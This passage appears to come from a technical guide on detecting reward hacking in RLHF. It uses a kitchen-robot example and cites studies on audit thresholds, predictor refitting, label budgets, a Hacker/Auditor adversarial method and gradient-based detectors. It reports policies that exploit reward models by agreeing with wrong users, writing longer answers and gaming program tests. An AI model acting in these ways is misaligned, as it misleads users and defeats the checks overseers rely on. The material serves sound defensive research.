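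Since the simulation generates every curve from a formula, these rates show how the rule works under the assumed conditions, not on real runs. The noise in the scores matters most. Even if the true reward stays the same, three independent estimates will fall twice in a row one time in six. The kitchen engineers should therefore also require a drop larger than chance would explain. With a standard error of 0.023 at each check, the difference between two checks has a standard error of 0.032, so a reasonable threshold is a drop of more than 0.064.

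They need a separate threshold for refitting the predictor. With 50 labels, the average overestimate has a standard error of 0.021, so anything above 0.042 is probably real. Here is how the two thresholds might work over three checks:

| Check | Mean prediction | Mean overestimate | Estimated true reward | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.60 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.65 | Refit the predictor |
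| 3, if they had not refitted | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.57 | Stop and go back to the policy from check 2 |

At check 2 the predictor clearly overestimates the reward, but the true reward has not fallen. Some overestimation is normal after training, so it is not by itself a reason to abandon the policy. The engineers should check whether the overestimate is larger among the episodes with the highest predictions, because training makes those episodes more common.

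The timing of checks should depend on how much the policy has changed, measured for instance by KL divergence, rather than on how much time has passed. Another 50 scores are unnecessary if the policy has hardly changed since the last check.

### Refitting the predictor

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, so the predictor was never updated with later behavior. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long volleys. This was probably because the early clips showed many lost points and few good attacks, so the predictor could learn that missing the ball is bad but not that winning a point is good. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

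*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the same problem in language models. The first policy writes mostly mediocre answers, so the reward model is trained on few good ones. This makes it inaccurate at high rewards, and training moves the policy toward answers in that range.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how best to refit. They ran four rounds, each with new comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and used a reward model with 7 billion weights as the true reward. The predictors had 70 or 160 million weights and the policy 410 million. Three results bear on the kitchen:

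- Fitting the predictor to the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample of constant size. Averaging the predictors from different rounds did not match it with the smaller predictors.
- Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it didn't recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.
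- Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The kitchen engineers should therefore add the audit labels to the 40 old ones, refit the predictor, and train again from the policy they had before the first round. Restarting loses any real skill the robot gained, but it also removes the habits the robot learned from the predictor's errors. The models in the study were small, and the alternatives to restarting worked better with larger predictors, so restarting may matter less with a stronger predictor.

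### Which episodes to label for fitting

An audit needs randomly selected episodes, but engineers can choose which episodes to use for fitting the predictor. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari and colleagues compared ways of choosing which states to label in small simulated worlds. They did not fit a reward predictor and set every missing reward to zero, so the results show which true rewards help the policy itself most.

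No single rule for choosing which states to label worked best everywhere. In a world of two rooms joined by a doorway, labeling 30 percent of the states at random gave an average return of 0.5 out of 1, while labeling often-visited states gave 0.1, probably because the recordings seldom pass through the doorway. On a grid beside a cliff, labeling 30 percent at random did far worse than the alternatives, with a return of −1,275, compared with −463 for states often visited in the original recordings and −93 for states the latest policy often visits. The gap between the last two supports taking labels from the current policy's behavior.

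They also searched for the best sets of labels. These included states along the best route, often starting with the goal, and states close to that route, which help the agent recover after a slip. Where a world had traps, the best sets included them early. For the kitchen, this suggests scoring some complete successes, some episodes in which the robot recovers from a mistake, and some in which it breaks something. The engineers may need fewer of each than they would with zero-filling, because a predictor can generalize from one broken plate to others.

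### Dividing the label budget

Studies often omit the labels used for checking from their reported budget. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) found this in research on wildlife monitoring and recommends setting separate budgets for training labels chosen by the program and representative evaluation labels, and reporting the split. When no ready-made predictor is available, *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) suggests randomly dividing the labels between fitting a predictor and estimation.

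There is little evidence on how best to divide the labels. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) split them between adapting a model of uncertainty and setting its threshold, for systems that answer questions about medical images. With the most labels, an even split had a better average than an uneven one in nine of ten comparisons. With fewer labels, using three quarters of them to set the threshold sometimes worked best.

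The kitchen engineers can get more from a limited number of labels by using most of them twice. Suppose the expert can score 150 more episodes. The engineers use 30 in each of three checks during training, with a standard error of 0.029, and 60 in the final check, with a standard error of 0.021. After each of the first three checks, they use 15 of its labels to fit the predictor and 15 to calibrate it, because the original calibration set covers only the old policy. A label used for fitting can't be used in a later check of that predictor. The engineers don't use the last 60 labels until they have chosen the final policy.

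They also have to decide how many unlabeled episodes to run for each label. Landesberg and Narayan give a square-root rule for dividing an evaluation budget. For the estimator above, the same kind of calculation gives

N/n = (σ_f/σ_e) · √(cost of a label / cost of an episode)

If a label costs 16 times as much as an episode, the kitchen needs about 10 episodes per label. With 50 labels and 500 episodes, the standard error is 0.027, only slightly higher than with 2,000 episodes.

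### Searching for exploits

A random sample of 50 episodes has a 36 percent chance of missing a behavior that occurs in 2 percent of episodes. To find such behavior before it spreads, engineers can train a second policy only to find the predictor's errors. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version of this method for language models.

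In the first, a "Hacker" model learns to write answers that get a high predicted reward, while an "Auditor" learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal features. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor catches it. For training the Auditor, the method picks Hacker answers that score higher than a human-preferred answer but whose features do not change in the direction that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on

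R̂ · A^γ

where A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine and γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, a predicted reward of 0.9 becomes 0.71 if A is 0.89 and 0.04 if A is 0.21.

The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of exploit: agreeing with users who are wrong, writing long answers, and gaming a program's tests. Lower is better in every row.

| Exploit | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble mean | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | With the Auditor |
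|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing when the user is wrong | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor did not make the policy less useful. With the Auditor, 38.4 percent of programs passed held-out tests, compared with 37.1 percent for training on one reward model.

Among 1,000 answers with high predicted rewards, the reward model gave genuine ones an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so its score was almost useless for telling them apart. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. Its error rate is less clear. Beigi and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 4 to 7 percent of genuine answers and missed 5 to 9 percent of exploits. They also report an average AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranked a random genuine answer above a random exploit 82 percent of the time.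 Error rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results can't come from the same test, and the AUC of 0.82 is safer to plan with.

The Auditor also performs poorly on unfamiliar exploits. When the training and test exploits differed and one of them was test gaming, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.62, close to guessing. Nor can the Auditor correct errors in the human judgments, such as a preference for answers that only look right.

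For the kitchen, the easier version is to retrain the predictor on the exploits. The engineers could train a policy in simulation with almost no limit on how far it may move, have the expert score the episodes that the predictor rates highest, and add those scores to the fitting set. They must leave these episodes out of the estimate of the real policy's average reward, because the episodes are not a random sample of that policy's behavior.

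### Warning signs between checks

The engineers can detect some signs of exploitation with few or no new labels, so they can track these signs continuously and run the next audit early if one appears.

Rising disagreement among the predictors is good evidence that the policy has reached unfamiliar behavior, but disagreement doesn't rise when the predictors all make the same error. Beigi and colleagues compared their method, which uses an Auditor, with one that uses ensemble disagreement to find exploits for retraining. With the disagreement method, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of wrongly agreeing with users was 47.6 percent, 11 points higher than with the Auditor.

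Predicted rewards higher than any in the labeled data need immediate attention, since no label supports them. The share that are exploits varies by task. Beigi and colleagues examined answers with predicted rewards above 0.85 and found that 70 percent were exploits in the test of agreeing with users and 99 percent in the test of gaming programs. For a kitchen predictor with a sigmoid output, the equivalent sign is a growing share of episodes with predictions near 1, although a robot that has mastered the task would produce the same pattern.

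Less varied behavior is the least reliable of these signs. Wolf and colleagues saw variety fall in the policies they kept training from round to round, which were also the ones that failed to recover. But a robot that has found the best way to clear a table will also repeat it. The engineers can watch a few of the repeated episodes to tell which has happened, which takes little time because the episodes are alike.

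Detectors for language models can also use the policy's internal computations. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate how the model's weights would have to change to make each answer more likely, compress the result, and sort the answers into two groups. A reviewer, which was a language model in the experiments, then inspects 16 answers from each group to decide which group contains the exploits. On logic and programming tasks, the method reached an F-score of about 80 percent. A language model that read the written reasoning reached about 40 percent on logic and 10 percent on programming. On mathematics, the method worked from the earliest checks but became less accurate once more than 90 percent of the answers were exploits, because the sorting tends to produce groups of similar size.

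An alarm can also be used to decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training a Llama 2 model when a detector of reward hacking raised the alarm, and GPT-4 judged the model's answers better than those of a model trained with a KL penalty.
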